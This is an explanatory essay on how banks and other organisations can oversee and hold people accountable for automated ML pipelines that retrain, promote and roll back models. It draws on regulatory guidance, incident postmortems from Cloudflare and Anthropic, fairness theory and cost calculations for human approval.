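# Oversight and accountability for machine learning pipelines that deploy and roll back models on their own

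## What an automated pipeline decides

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers supply past cases with the right answers (labels), and training fits a relation between the two that the model applies to new cases. That relation becomes less accurate as the world changes, so organisations retrain their models on newer data, test the new versions and replace the old ones. Many have automated this work with a pipeline, a series of steps that trains, tests, releases, monitors and withdraws models.

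Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and found a continual loop of collecting data, experimenting, evaluating in several stages and watching for drops in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), the same team's later paper on these interviews, reports that most technical steps in the engineers' pipelines run automatically and that a new model typically reaches a growing share of users. Organisations differ in how much they automate, which Microsoft describes with a five-level scale that Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues summarise in *AI Application Operations* (2026). At level 2, training is automatic but people still release the model. At level 3, the release is automatic too, and at level 4 the system retrains and improves its models continuously. The step from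 level 2 to level 3 matters most for oversight, because a person no longer decides whether a particular model goes live.

A hypothetical bank runs 40 card-fraud models, and every night its pipeline trains a candidate to replace each one. The pipeline then decides whether to promote each candidate, which means letting it replace the live model that currently serves customers. That makes 40 decisions a night, or 14,600 a year. In an ordinary model review, a committee reads the documents on one model and signs off on the assumption that the model will stay roughly as described, but at this bank it may be replaced by the next morning.

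### One candidate, from new data to withdrawal

The pipeline first decides whether to retrain the model or wait. It can retrain on a schedule, as at the bank, or in response to a measurement. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* lists both triggers and gives the usual order of the steps that follow: the pipeline checks and transforms the data, trains a candidate model, evaluates it against criteria set beforehand, registers it with a record of its origins, and deploys it.

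The usual reason to retrain a model is drift, which is a change in the data or in the relationship the model has learned that makes its predictions worse. If a fraud ring invents a new trick, the relationship between a payment's features and fraud changes. If customers start spending abroad in the summer, the inputs change but that relationship may not. Changes in the inputs are fairly easy to detect, but as Arnold, Boston and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle*, they need not lower accuracy, so alarms based on them will often be false. A broken data feed, such as one in which the currency field starts to arrive empty, is worse because errors rise just as they would under real drift, and a model retrained on the feed learns the fault.

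So a pipeline needs to be able to leave the live model in place. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that can do this and gives a complete set of rules for these decisions. The pipeline retrains only if a detector has flagged drift, enough of the recent cases have labels (70% by default), and the live model has lost at least a set amount of accuracy. If the detector has flagged drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the pipeline alerts a person and keeps the live model running.

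The condition about labels is the difficult one for a bank, because the bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it weeks later. This gap between making a prediction and learning whether it was right is called the label delay. Because of it, the pipeline's measures of its inputs are current, but its measures of accuracy are only as recent as the newest labelled payments.

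After training comes the promotion test, the checks that a candidate must pass before promotion. Typically the pipeline runs the candidate on past cases that it kept out of training and compares the score with a fixed bar, or with the live model's score on the same cases. The decision is to promote or to keep what is there. (How such tests go wrong is a large subject of its own.)

A candidate that passes usually takes over in stages. In a canary release, the pipeline gives it a small share of real traffic and compares it with the live model before going further. *ML Operations* gives the example of an online shop that tries a new recommendation model on 5% of its traffic. Under the rules of Sadeghian and colleagues, the candidate first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model stays loaded and scores the same cases in the background. At each stage the pipeline either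 widens the share or rolls back, which means withdrawing the new version and restoring the earlier one. It rolls back if the candidate does worse than the live model by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt. It also rolls back if the labels don't arrive in time, so that a candidate can't pass without being checked.

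A canary that counts only labelled cases must wait for the labels to arrive at both stages, and these rules allow only one candidate at a time. The hypothetical bank therefore cannot run such a canary to its end and also start a new candidate every night. Its nightly promotions have to rely on weaker evidence than the word "test" suggests: older labelled payments and signals that need no labels, such as the share of payments a candidate would block.

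Once the candidate becomes the live model, the pipeline monitors it and, as before, can carry on, alert someone, retrain or roll back. In 2020, Arnold and colleagues observed that automatic rollback techniques already existed but needed a meaningful signal of quality, which a typical deployment often lacked. They proposed estimating accuracy on unlabelled traffic and tracking business figures such as sales or clicks.

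A hold is a period after a rollback in which the pipeline may not retrain or promote a model. Sadeghian and colleagues make the hold depend on the cause of the rollback. If the cause was corrupted data, the hold lasts until the inputs have been clean for a while or a long timer runs out, and nothing overrides it. If the cause was only a bad candidate model, a severe drop in the restored model's accuracy can end the hold early. If no earlier version is fit to serve either, the only option left is to switch the model off and let fixed rules or staff handle the payments.

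Adding more of these steps does not always improve results. Sadeghian and colleagues expected their rules to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but the rules did not do so in tests on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly synthetic. When a retrain was weighted no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and rollback with it, improved the net score on 11 of the 13 streams. However, that score counts every wrong prediction equally, so it does not distinguish between a bank that blocks ten thousand legitimate cards in one evening and one that makes ten thousand scattered errors over a year. A canary is meant to guard against the first problem.

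### What settles each decision

An automated pipeline uses decision rules to determine when to promote, roll back or retrain a model. The simplest is a fixed threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) uses one as a baseline, retraining the model when a drift score stays above 1.8 for three consecutive batches of data. Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do, but it is brittle. In the same study, a threshold tuned on flight delay data did not work reliably on electricity market data.

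A statistical test makes some allowance for luck. Sadeghian and colleagues use one at the end of the canary. They set aside every case that both models got right or both got wrong, because such cases carry no information about which model is better. If the candidate alone was right *a* times and the live model alone was right *b* times, the rule computes

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and promotes the candidate if z is at least 1. With 60 against 40, z is 2 and the candidate goes in. With 52 against 48, z is 0.4 and the live model stays. The bar is low: a candidate exactly as good as the live model would clear it about one time in six. They accordingly call it a threshold on evidence and do not claim conventional significance.

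With a learned policy, nobody writes down the threshold. Valli V and Ji propose a program that chooses between updating the model and deferring. Their title uses the word "agent", but the program doesn't involve a language model. For each option, it estimates the reward from the current signals, adds a bonus if it has little data on that option, and picks the option with the larger total. The reward is the change in the model's performance minus penalties for computing time and for each update. Replayed on the flight-delay data, the policy updated the model in 1.6% of batches, against 11.5% for the threshold rule. It also reached a higher F1 (0.21 against 0.15), a score that combines the share of delays a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

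These results are weak evidence for letting a learned policy run anything. The underlying model hardly beat chance under any policy, the experiment replayed old data, and the policy decided only about retraining, not promotion. A side experiment in the same paper is more instructive, because the policy made about 169 updates when the reward measured accuracy and about 8 when it measured F1. Whoever picks the reward determines the policy's behaviour about as surely as someone picking a threshold would, but with much less idea of what that behaviour will be.

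The last kind of rule is an agent, a system built on a language model that plans and carries out actions with software tools. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) describe one at Meta in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*. It proposes changes to models that rank advertisements, edits the code in an isolated copy, starts the training runs, works out whether a failed run was caused by the machines or by the idea, and writes up a proposal. An engineer can approve, amend or stop the work at the end of every stage, so the agent does not promote models by itself. An agent allowed to do that would be a decision rule that nobody could read in advance, because it might reach its decision in a different way each time.

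### Where people stand

People can approve each action before it takes effect (human in the loop), watch and step in (on the loop), or review the results afterwards (over the loop), though different fields use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest a clearer test for the first two, which is whether the process still produces its output if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if it doesn't and a switch if it does. An engineer at the bank who must click before any candidate goes live is a gate, even if the clicking has become routine. If the candidate instead goes live after an hour unless she vetoes it, she is a switch, though her screen might look nearly identical.

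*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching the process keeps it fast but relies on attention, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but finds harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux note that review also can't change the decision under review, only what the process does from then on. They add that people can also exert influence before the system runs, by setting limits on what it may do.

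One person may hold different positions for different decisions. The bank's lead engineer could be a gate for any change to the promotion threshold but see the promotions themselves only in a monthly report. The bank could then truthfully say that it "has a human in the loop", even though she approved none of the 14,600 promotions individually.

### Who answers

Governance means all the rules, roles and records an organisation uses to direct and check its models. Oversight is narrower and means watching a system with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no means of doing so. They also separate oversight of single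 outputs in real time from oversight of a system's behaviour over days or weeks. Their example of an intervention in the second case is a developer who notices drift and has the model retrained. An automated pipeline does this retraining itself, so the retraining also needs oversight.

Accountability concerns what happens after the act. The standard account comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who was writing about European Union institutions. Bovens summarises accountability as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct" and treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must inform the forum about its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine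 to a ruined reputation. Bovens argues that if the actor can't face consequences, it is only supplying information on a non-committal basis.

His definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which organisations often offer in its place. The bank could log every promotion and open the log to all its staff, and still no one would owe anyone an explanation. The bank exercises control by setting the threshold at 1.8, but accountability begins only when an auditor can ask why it chose that number and somebody has to reply. The pipeline cannot fill that role because, although it can produce a record, it has no conduct to justify and cannot suffer consequences.

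If the bank had a person read every decision, a night's 40 decisions would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at ten minutes each, every day of the year, and ten minutes allows only a brief look. At an hour each, they would take 14,600 hours a year, or eight to nine full-time jobs. A rich bank could pay for that, but its reviewers would still have to wait weeks for the labels that show whether a night's promotions were right. The pipeline makes another 280 decisions during each week of delay, and a reviewer's approval of them before the labels arrive is only a formality.

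Suppose a candidate model promoted at three in the morning starts refusing honest customers. The engineer who wrote the promotion test two years ago has left. Another team owns the data feed, a manager approved the whole pipeline, and the engineer on duty had an hour to veto the promotion but was asleep. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contributed that an outsider cannot tell whom to hold accountable. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply his scheme to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and list this problem among the barriers to accountability, along with the habit of blaming the computer. They read him as asking for four things to be settled: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For a single model with a signed approval form, the person who signed is at least a possible answer to the first. No person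 made the bank's 14,600 promotions one by one, so it is harder to say who is accountable for them.

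## Listing the decisions that a review of each model misses

Banks were reviewing their models long before anyone automated promotions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issue joint guidance on how to do it. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the old version, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the hypothetical bank with 40 fraud models is American and that large, its reviewers will probably start from SR 26-2, so the guidance is a fair test of how much a model-by-model review covers.

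### How banks review a single model

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank typically keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand the risks of each. People with the right expertise then validate each model by checking whether it performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. They examine its design, assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what happened afterwards. Once the bank has approved the model, staff monitor it in case customers, products or markets change, and adjust or rebuild it if its performance gets worse. The more the bank relies on a model, the more thorough this work should be.

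The procedure suits a model that people change now and then. At the hypothetical bank, trouble starts with the agencies' remark that validation generally happens before a model's first use. If every candidate counts as a new model, the bank owes 14,600 validations a year. If a retrained model counts as the same model, the bank validates 40 models once and nobody examines the versions that follow. The agencies say only that the timing of validation varies with, among other things, the frequency and scope of model changes. (Some other financial supervisors have written rules for models that adjust themselves.)

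Even if the bank could complete all 14,600 validations, its files would not cover the promotion rule, the order in which candidates go live, or which models use other models' outputs. All 40 models share the promotion rule, so an error in it can affect all of them in one night. The bank would also validate each model without checking the configuration around it: the table that routes a payment to one model or another, the score above which the bank blocks the payment, and the list of inputs that the model reads.

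### Changing one model affects the others

These omissions matter more because the parts are almost never independent, as *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google. The paper sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so when the values of one input shift, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all the others. Changes to the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

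Suppose one of the bank's 40 models estimates how risky each merchant is, and the other models use that estimate as an input. For years it has rated petrol stations as too safe, and the other models have learned to compensate by scoring payments at "safe" petrol stations as somewhat riskier. One night the pipeline trains a better merchant model that rates petrol stations correctly, and it passes its test and goes live. The other models still compensate for the old error, so they start blocking honest drivers' payments. Sculley and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which a silent correction to an input harms every model that had adapted to the mistake. Retraining the other models the next night won't fully fix the problem, because most of their labelled payments still carry the old merchant ratings.

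A review of the merchant model would have correctly found that it was an improvement. To foresee the harm, someone would have needed to know which other models used its output, which can be hard to find out. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. At the bank, for example, a marketing team might be using fraud scores from a log file to decide which customers to offer a higher credit limit.

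Improving one model can also make the average of several models worse. Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes, and this benefit shrinks if the improved model's remaining mistakes coincide with those of the other models.

Fixed cut-offs are a simpler case. If the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.9, a candidate model may rank payments from safe to suspicious more accurately but give higher scores overall, so that the same cut-off blocks three payments in a thousand instead of one (illustrative figures). The candidate still passes if the promotion test measures only the ranking. Sculley and colleagues note that a manually set threshold may become invalid whenever a model updates on new data, and that updating many thresholds across many models by hand is slow and brittle.

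The live model also affects the data used to train its successors. When it blocks a payment, for example, the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. This is a feedback loop, and Sculley and colleagues think such loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually.

The paper is an experience report and doesn't include data on how often any of this happens. It also doesn't support going back to manual releases. It describes common processes with many manual steps as a warning sign, and automated responses as often well worth building. Oversight therefore requires somebody to look after the connections between models, which no single model's reviewer is in a position to do.

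### Fair models can make an unfair system

Fairness is a property that banks often check one model at a time. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that this can fail. They work mainly with individual fairness, the requirement that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. More exactly, someone sets a distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v for the task at hand, and a model that gives them the chances p(u) and p(v) of a yes is fair if

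|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

for every pair.

Here is an illustrative example for the bank. Ana and Ben have such similar histories that the bank wants their chances of a blocked payment to differ by at most one percentage point. One fraud model blocks 1% of Ana's payments and 2% of Ben's, which is within the limit. Now suppose each payment has to pass *n* such models, any of which can block it, and that they decide independently. The chance of a block is

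1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two models, that comes to 1.99% for Ana and 3.96% for Ben, a gap of almost two points. With ten models, the gap grows to nearly nine points (9.6% for Ana and 18.3% for Ben), even though every model is still fair on its own.

The gap would be smaller with real fraud models, which learn from much the same payments and tend to make the same mistakes. Dwork and Ilvento's theorem also shows only that some sets of fair models combine unfairly in this way, not that all do. They give a condition under which a fair model can be added to a fair set without harm, but it requires everyone's chance of the outcome to be at least one half under both the existing set and the new model. That may hold for their main examples, which are outcomes people want, such as admission to at least one college, but blocked payments should be far rarer. So the bank can't assume that the combination is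 fair and has to measure it.

Models can also interfere with each other when they compete for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of two advertisers, one offering jobs and one selling household goods, who bid for a single slot on a web page. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the job advertiser bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. The household advertiser bids for the first person 60% of the time and the second 20%, perhaps because the first buys more, and always wins when both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advert with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though neither advertiser treated anyone unfairly by the standard of its own task.

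The paper's next example is more worrying for anyone who retrains automatically. Suppose household advertisers bid aggressively for new mothers, and a job advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women. It raises its bids for women until it reaches as many women as men. It now reaches many more women without young children but still hardly any new mothers, because it keeps losing those auctions. A pipeline that adjusts its models until a group statistic looks right could leave out a subgroup in the same way, and its data may not even include the characteristic that defines the subgroup, in this case parenthood.

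Group statistics can also make a minor problem look serious. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a yes, while in a second group half the people have a 100% chance and half have 50%, so the averages are equal. After two attempts, the chance of at least one yes averages 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, even though the gap between any two individuals' chances has not grown. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough to judge it fair or unfair. For the bank, that means tracking which customers the whole system blocks before and after each night's model promotions.

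### Whether SR 26-2 covers a promotion threshold

The agencies do ask banks to look beyond single models. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes sound practice as assessing both the risk of each model and the aggregate risk of all of them. Aggregate risk comes from dependencies among models, shared data and assumptions, and any other factor that could harm several models at once. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

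It's less clear that these experts would look at the rule that promotes models. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based processes and software with no such theory underlying their design or use. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

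The guidance's definition of a model covers some of the decision rules that a pipeline might use, but not all of them. A fixed threshold, such as "promote the candidate if it catches at least as much fraud as the live model on last month's labelled payments", is deterministic and returns yes or no, so on its own it is probably not a model. A compliance officer could argue either way about a statistical test, which is clearly based on theory but may be only a one-line formula, and so hardly "complex". A learned policy that estimates the reward of each option fits the definition well, but the footnote excludes an AI agent. A bank that replaces a learned policy with an AI agent therefore takes its decision rule outside the guidance while making the rule harder to predict.

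I don't think the bank should read the exclusions as permission to ignore the threshold, and the text gives it little reason to.

A threshold shared by 40 models could harm several of them at once, so it belongs in the assessment of aggregate risk even if it is not a model. The definition also allows a "system" to be a model, so the bank could treat the whole pipeline as a model. Under the footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tools, processes or systems that the guidance doesn't cover, which is broad enough to include a threshold as well as an agent.

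None of this is enforceable. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not complying, although they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), predicts that examiners will still ask about monitoring and effective challenge for AI agents. It also points out that SR 11-7 assigned each model a named owner and an independent validator, which is harder to do when one agent's output is the next one's input. The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announces plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

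For now, the bank has to decide for itself to ask the people who challenge its models to review the threshold. They could replay last year's 14,600 promotion decisions with the threshold a little higher and a little lower, then use the labels that have since arrived to see which promotions would have changed and whether the bank would have been better off. Someone validating one model at a time would have no reason to run this test.

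### Two failures outside the models

Two companies have published detailed accounts of failures in which the models' weights, the numbers that training sets, were not at fault.

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites, and one of its products uses a machine learning model to score each request for signs that a bot sent it. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. In November 2025, a database query was producing a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributed each version to all the machines in its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

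According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The query then began to return duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that read the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The first errors on customer traffic appeared at 11:28. Cloudflare writes that most of its core traffic stopped flowing. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06.

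An automated test quickly caught the symptom, at 11:31, but finding the cause took about two hours. Only some parts of the database had received the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

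Cloudflare (2026) explains in later posts that nothing stopped the file because configuration changes skipped the gradual release used for new software. The company releases software to its own employees first, then to a growing share of customers, and reverses it automatically if something looks wrong. Configuration reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare describes the November change as an automatic update to its bot classifier, but its release process treated the change as configuration. The company has since extended gradual release and automatic rollback to configuration, and machines that can't read a new file now keep using the old one. The failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes according to these posts, but the original timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the main fix.

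The second case unfolded more slowly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude language models for users. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and completed it on the last platform on 18 September.

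The other two faults began in late August. A misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, until Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. A change to the code that picks each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Engineers had just removed an old workaround that masked the bug, because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. They reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic either fault affected.

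Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases didn't catch these problems. Anthropic says this was partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they barely showed up in the results. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

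Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another round of complaints, from the following spring, to three changes in the product around the models: a lower default for how long they reason, a bug that kept deleting their earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of tests. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations run afterwards showed a 3% drop on one of them.

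These are the companies' own accounts, and they can't show what share of failures arises outside the models. Anthropic's cases are also weak evidence about automation, because its own staff deployed the changes it describes. But in both companies' cases, a reviewer who examined only the weights would have found no problem.

### Listing decisions and asking four questions

The alternative is to make a second list next to the inventory, with one line for each kind of decision that can change what customers experience. For the hypothetical bank it might look like this:

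- whether to accept the night's data
- whether to retrain a model
- whether to promote a candidate
- in what order candidates go live
- whether to roll back
- when to start and end a hold
- which model scores which payments
- above what score the bank blocks a payment
- which features and shared tables the models read
- whether to change any of the rules that settle these decisions

This list has ten lines, and the inventory has 40. A forty-first fraud model would add a line to the inventory but probably not to this list. The bank should write down who or what makes each decision, on what evidence, and how many models it affects. An organisation is most likely to leave out the last four lines, because they look like settings.

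Safety engineers can examine such a list using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply the method to real systems. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. At the bank, these would be fraud it has to pay for and honest customers whose cards it refuses. Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what information comes back. The pipeline controls the models, engineers control the pipeline's rules, and another team controls the data feed. Information about accuracy comes back weeks late.

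The analysts then ask how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways: not taking the action causes a hazard; taking it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. In the last step, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The table applies the list to promotion and rollback at the hypothetical bank.

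| Question | Promotion | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| What if the pipeline doesn't do it? | The live model stays in place after a fraud ring changes its methods, and losses grow every night. | A model that refuses honest customers keeps running until enough of them complain. |
| What if the pipeline does it wrongly? | A candidate trained on a broken data feed goes live, because the test cases came from the same feed. | The monitor mistakes holiday spending for a fault and restores a model that misses the newest kind of fraud. |
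| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | A new merchant model goes live before the models that use its ratings have adapted to them. | The old model returns before the old feature table does, and it reads columns it never trained on. |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The changeover stalls halfway, and two versions treat the same customer differently for weeks. | The pipeline restores some of the models that a bad feed has damaged and leaves the rest, or an old model stays live for months because nobody ends the hold. |

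A good validator with time to look at it might catch the candidate trained on the broken feed. The other entries involve timing, other models, or a decision not to act, and wouldn't appear in any one model's file. Each entry should lead to a requirement that someone can check. For example, the broken feed calls for test cases from a separate source, and the merchant model calls for a record of which models use its output.

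Some hazards appear only when the effects of all the models are added together. Each of the 40 candidates could block slightly more payments than its predecessor, too few to fail any single test, but together they could turn away many customers in one night. Errors in the tests themselves also add up over 14,600 decisions a year. Sculley and colleagues recommend "action limits" for systems that act on the world. Here, that could mean a ceiling on the share of payments that the bank blocks across all its models. When the system reaches the limit, it alerts people to investigate. The limit has to be loose enough that it doesn't trigger an alert on every busy shopping day.

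STPA gives no probabilities, so the bank can't use it to decide which entries deserve the most money. It is also only as complete as the diagram. People who thought of Cloudflare's feature file as mere configuration might never have listed "distribute the feature file" or asked what happens if the file is wrong, though both are easy to do in hindsight. That's a good reason to bring in the independent experts of SR 26-2 at this stage and have them draw their own diagram before they see the one by the team that built the pipeline. The bank should also check the list after every incident to see whether it included the decision that caused the incident.

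## Deciding which decisions the pipeline may take alone

The ten kinds of decision on the bank's list need different amounts of supervision. Retraining a model uses some computing time and affects no customer until the model goes live, whereas a new blocking score can affect every customer within seconds. To sort the decisions, the bank needs to know how much harm a mistake does per hour, how soon somebody notices the mistake, how much of the harm can be undone, how fast the bank has to respond, and how good the record of similar decisions is.

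The total harm from a bad model depends on both the harm per hour and how long the bank takes to notice. Suppose a model that blocks honest customers' payments costs $2,000 an hour (illustrative, like all the bank's figures in this section). The share of blocked payments jumps immediately, so the bank might roll back within six hours, at a cost of $12,000. If a model instead lets a new kind of fraud through, there is no such signal until the labels arrive. After three weeks at the same hourly rate, the bank has lost about $1 million.

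A pipeline's track record justifies letting it take a decision alone only if the record covers similar decisions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for widening the permissions of AI agents. It does not assume that old observations still apply, and it treats results from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as specific to that environment. By that standard, a year of good nightly promotions is weak evidence about a new type of model.

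Some decisions will not fit any category planned in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern that sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the forbidden actions, approves the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. That is a sensible default for a pipeline too, as long as the person receives few enough decisions to avoid rubber-stamping them.

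### Why promotion can wait and rollback often can't

Delaying a deployment for approval usually costs little, because yesterday's model can run for another day unless a fraud ring has just changed its methods. Delaying a rollback can be more expensive, because the suspect model keeps running and costs $2,000 an hour if the suspicion is right.

Suppose the engineer on duty takes an hour to respond, and an unnecessary rollback costs $500 because the older model misses a little more fraud until the next night. If *a* is the chance that the alarm is right, waiting for her costs *a* × $2,000 on average, and rolling back at once costs (1 − *a*) × $500. Immediate rollback is therefore cheaper whenever *a* is above 20%, even if almost four alarms in five are false. She can look for the cause afterwards. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, that search took engineers about two hours.

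Rollback can fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put simulated robots through six rounds of skill upgrades. When new versions went live unchecked, the robots completed 72.9% of their tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With automatic checks before activation and monitoring after it, they completed 67.4%, with no unsafe activations. When a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded only 79.8% of the time. Simulated robots are a poor guide to how often rollback would fail in a bank's pipeline, but the result is a reason to alert a person whenever a pipeline rolls back by itself.

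### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring the old model file may take seconds, but it doesn't reverse what the bad model did. A driver whose card the model declined at a petrol station has already paid with another bank's card or walked home. A payment the model should have stopped has reached the fraudster. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that the software company Rubrik can restore files, databases and configurations from snapshots after an AI agent damages them. A manager at Rubrik warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

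The bad model also affects the training data, where blocked payments may lack labels and missed fraud counts as honest until cardholders dispute it. The pipeline trains new candidates on this data on the following nights, so the harm can continue for weeks after the rollback. The bank can limit this by marking every payment that the bad model scored and keeping those payments out of training until their labels arrive, but new candidates then miss some examples of the newest fraud.

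Sometimes the bank can delay a payment that it couldn't reverse. If it holds large transfers to new recipients for an hour on the first night of a new model, a rollback within that hour still prevents the loss. Honest customers would resent such a delay on everyday purchases, so it suits only a few kinds of payment.

### When a person's approval is worth its cost

Suppose 1,000 candidates have passed the promotion test. If a share p of them is harmful, and a reviewer catches a share d of the harmful ones, she stops 1,000 × p × d bad promotions. Each would have done harm H before a rollback, and each of the 1,000 reviews costs c, including the cost of the delay. Dividing by 1,000, approval pays if

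p × d × H > c

For the bank's nightly candidates, let p be 1.2%, which depends on how good the promotion test is, and let d be 30%, a modest assumption about reviewers. If H is $12,000 and c is $50, approval is worth 0.012 × 0.30 × $12,000 = $43 per candidate, which is less than the $50 it costs. H might be $100,000 for a new type of model, because the bank understands its faults less well and would take longer to contain them. With the same p and d, approval is then worth $360, enough to justify a much longer review.

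Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If an output is correct with probability q, and an error remains after review with probability r, review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/H

Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p(1 − d) gives the bank's inequality. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, and he cautions that reviewers differ in skill and can introduce errors. At the bank, such an error would be rejecting a good candidate, and c should include the cost of that error.

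The answer depends heavily on d, the number that the bank is least likely to know:

| Share of harmful candidates the reviewer catches | Value of approving a nightly candidate (H = $12,000) | Value of approving a new type of model (H = $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 | $60 |
| 10% | $14 | $120 |
| 30% | $43 | $360 |
| 50% | $72 | $600 |
| 70% | $101 | $840 |

Approval of nightly candidates is worth its cost once the reviewer catches about 35% of the harmful ones. For a new type of model, catching about 4% is enough. A large error in any of the inputs would not change the conclusion about new types of model, but it could change the one about nightly candidates. Approving a nightly candidate would be worth slightly more than $50 if the bank took seven hours to roll back instead of six, and $14 if it took two. So the bank can probably reduce the harm from nightly promotions more by improving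 its monitoring than by debating whether to require approval.

The burden of a review also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay a review causes to other work in the reviewer's queue, which grows when her time is scarce. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows how much such a burden can affect whether a robot should act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person first. When asking carries a penalty of 1 unit, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 82% of the time. This threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. A review that is worthwhile during the day may therefore not be worth waking someone for at night.

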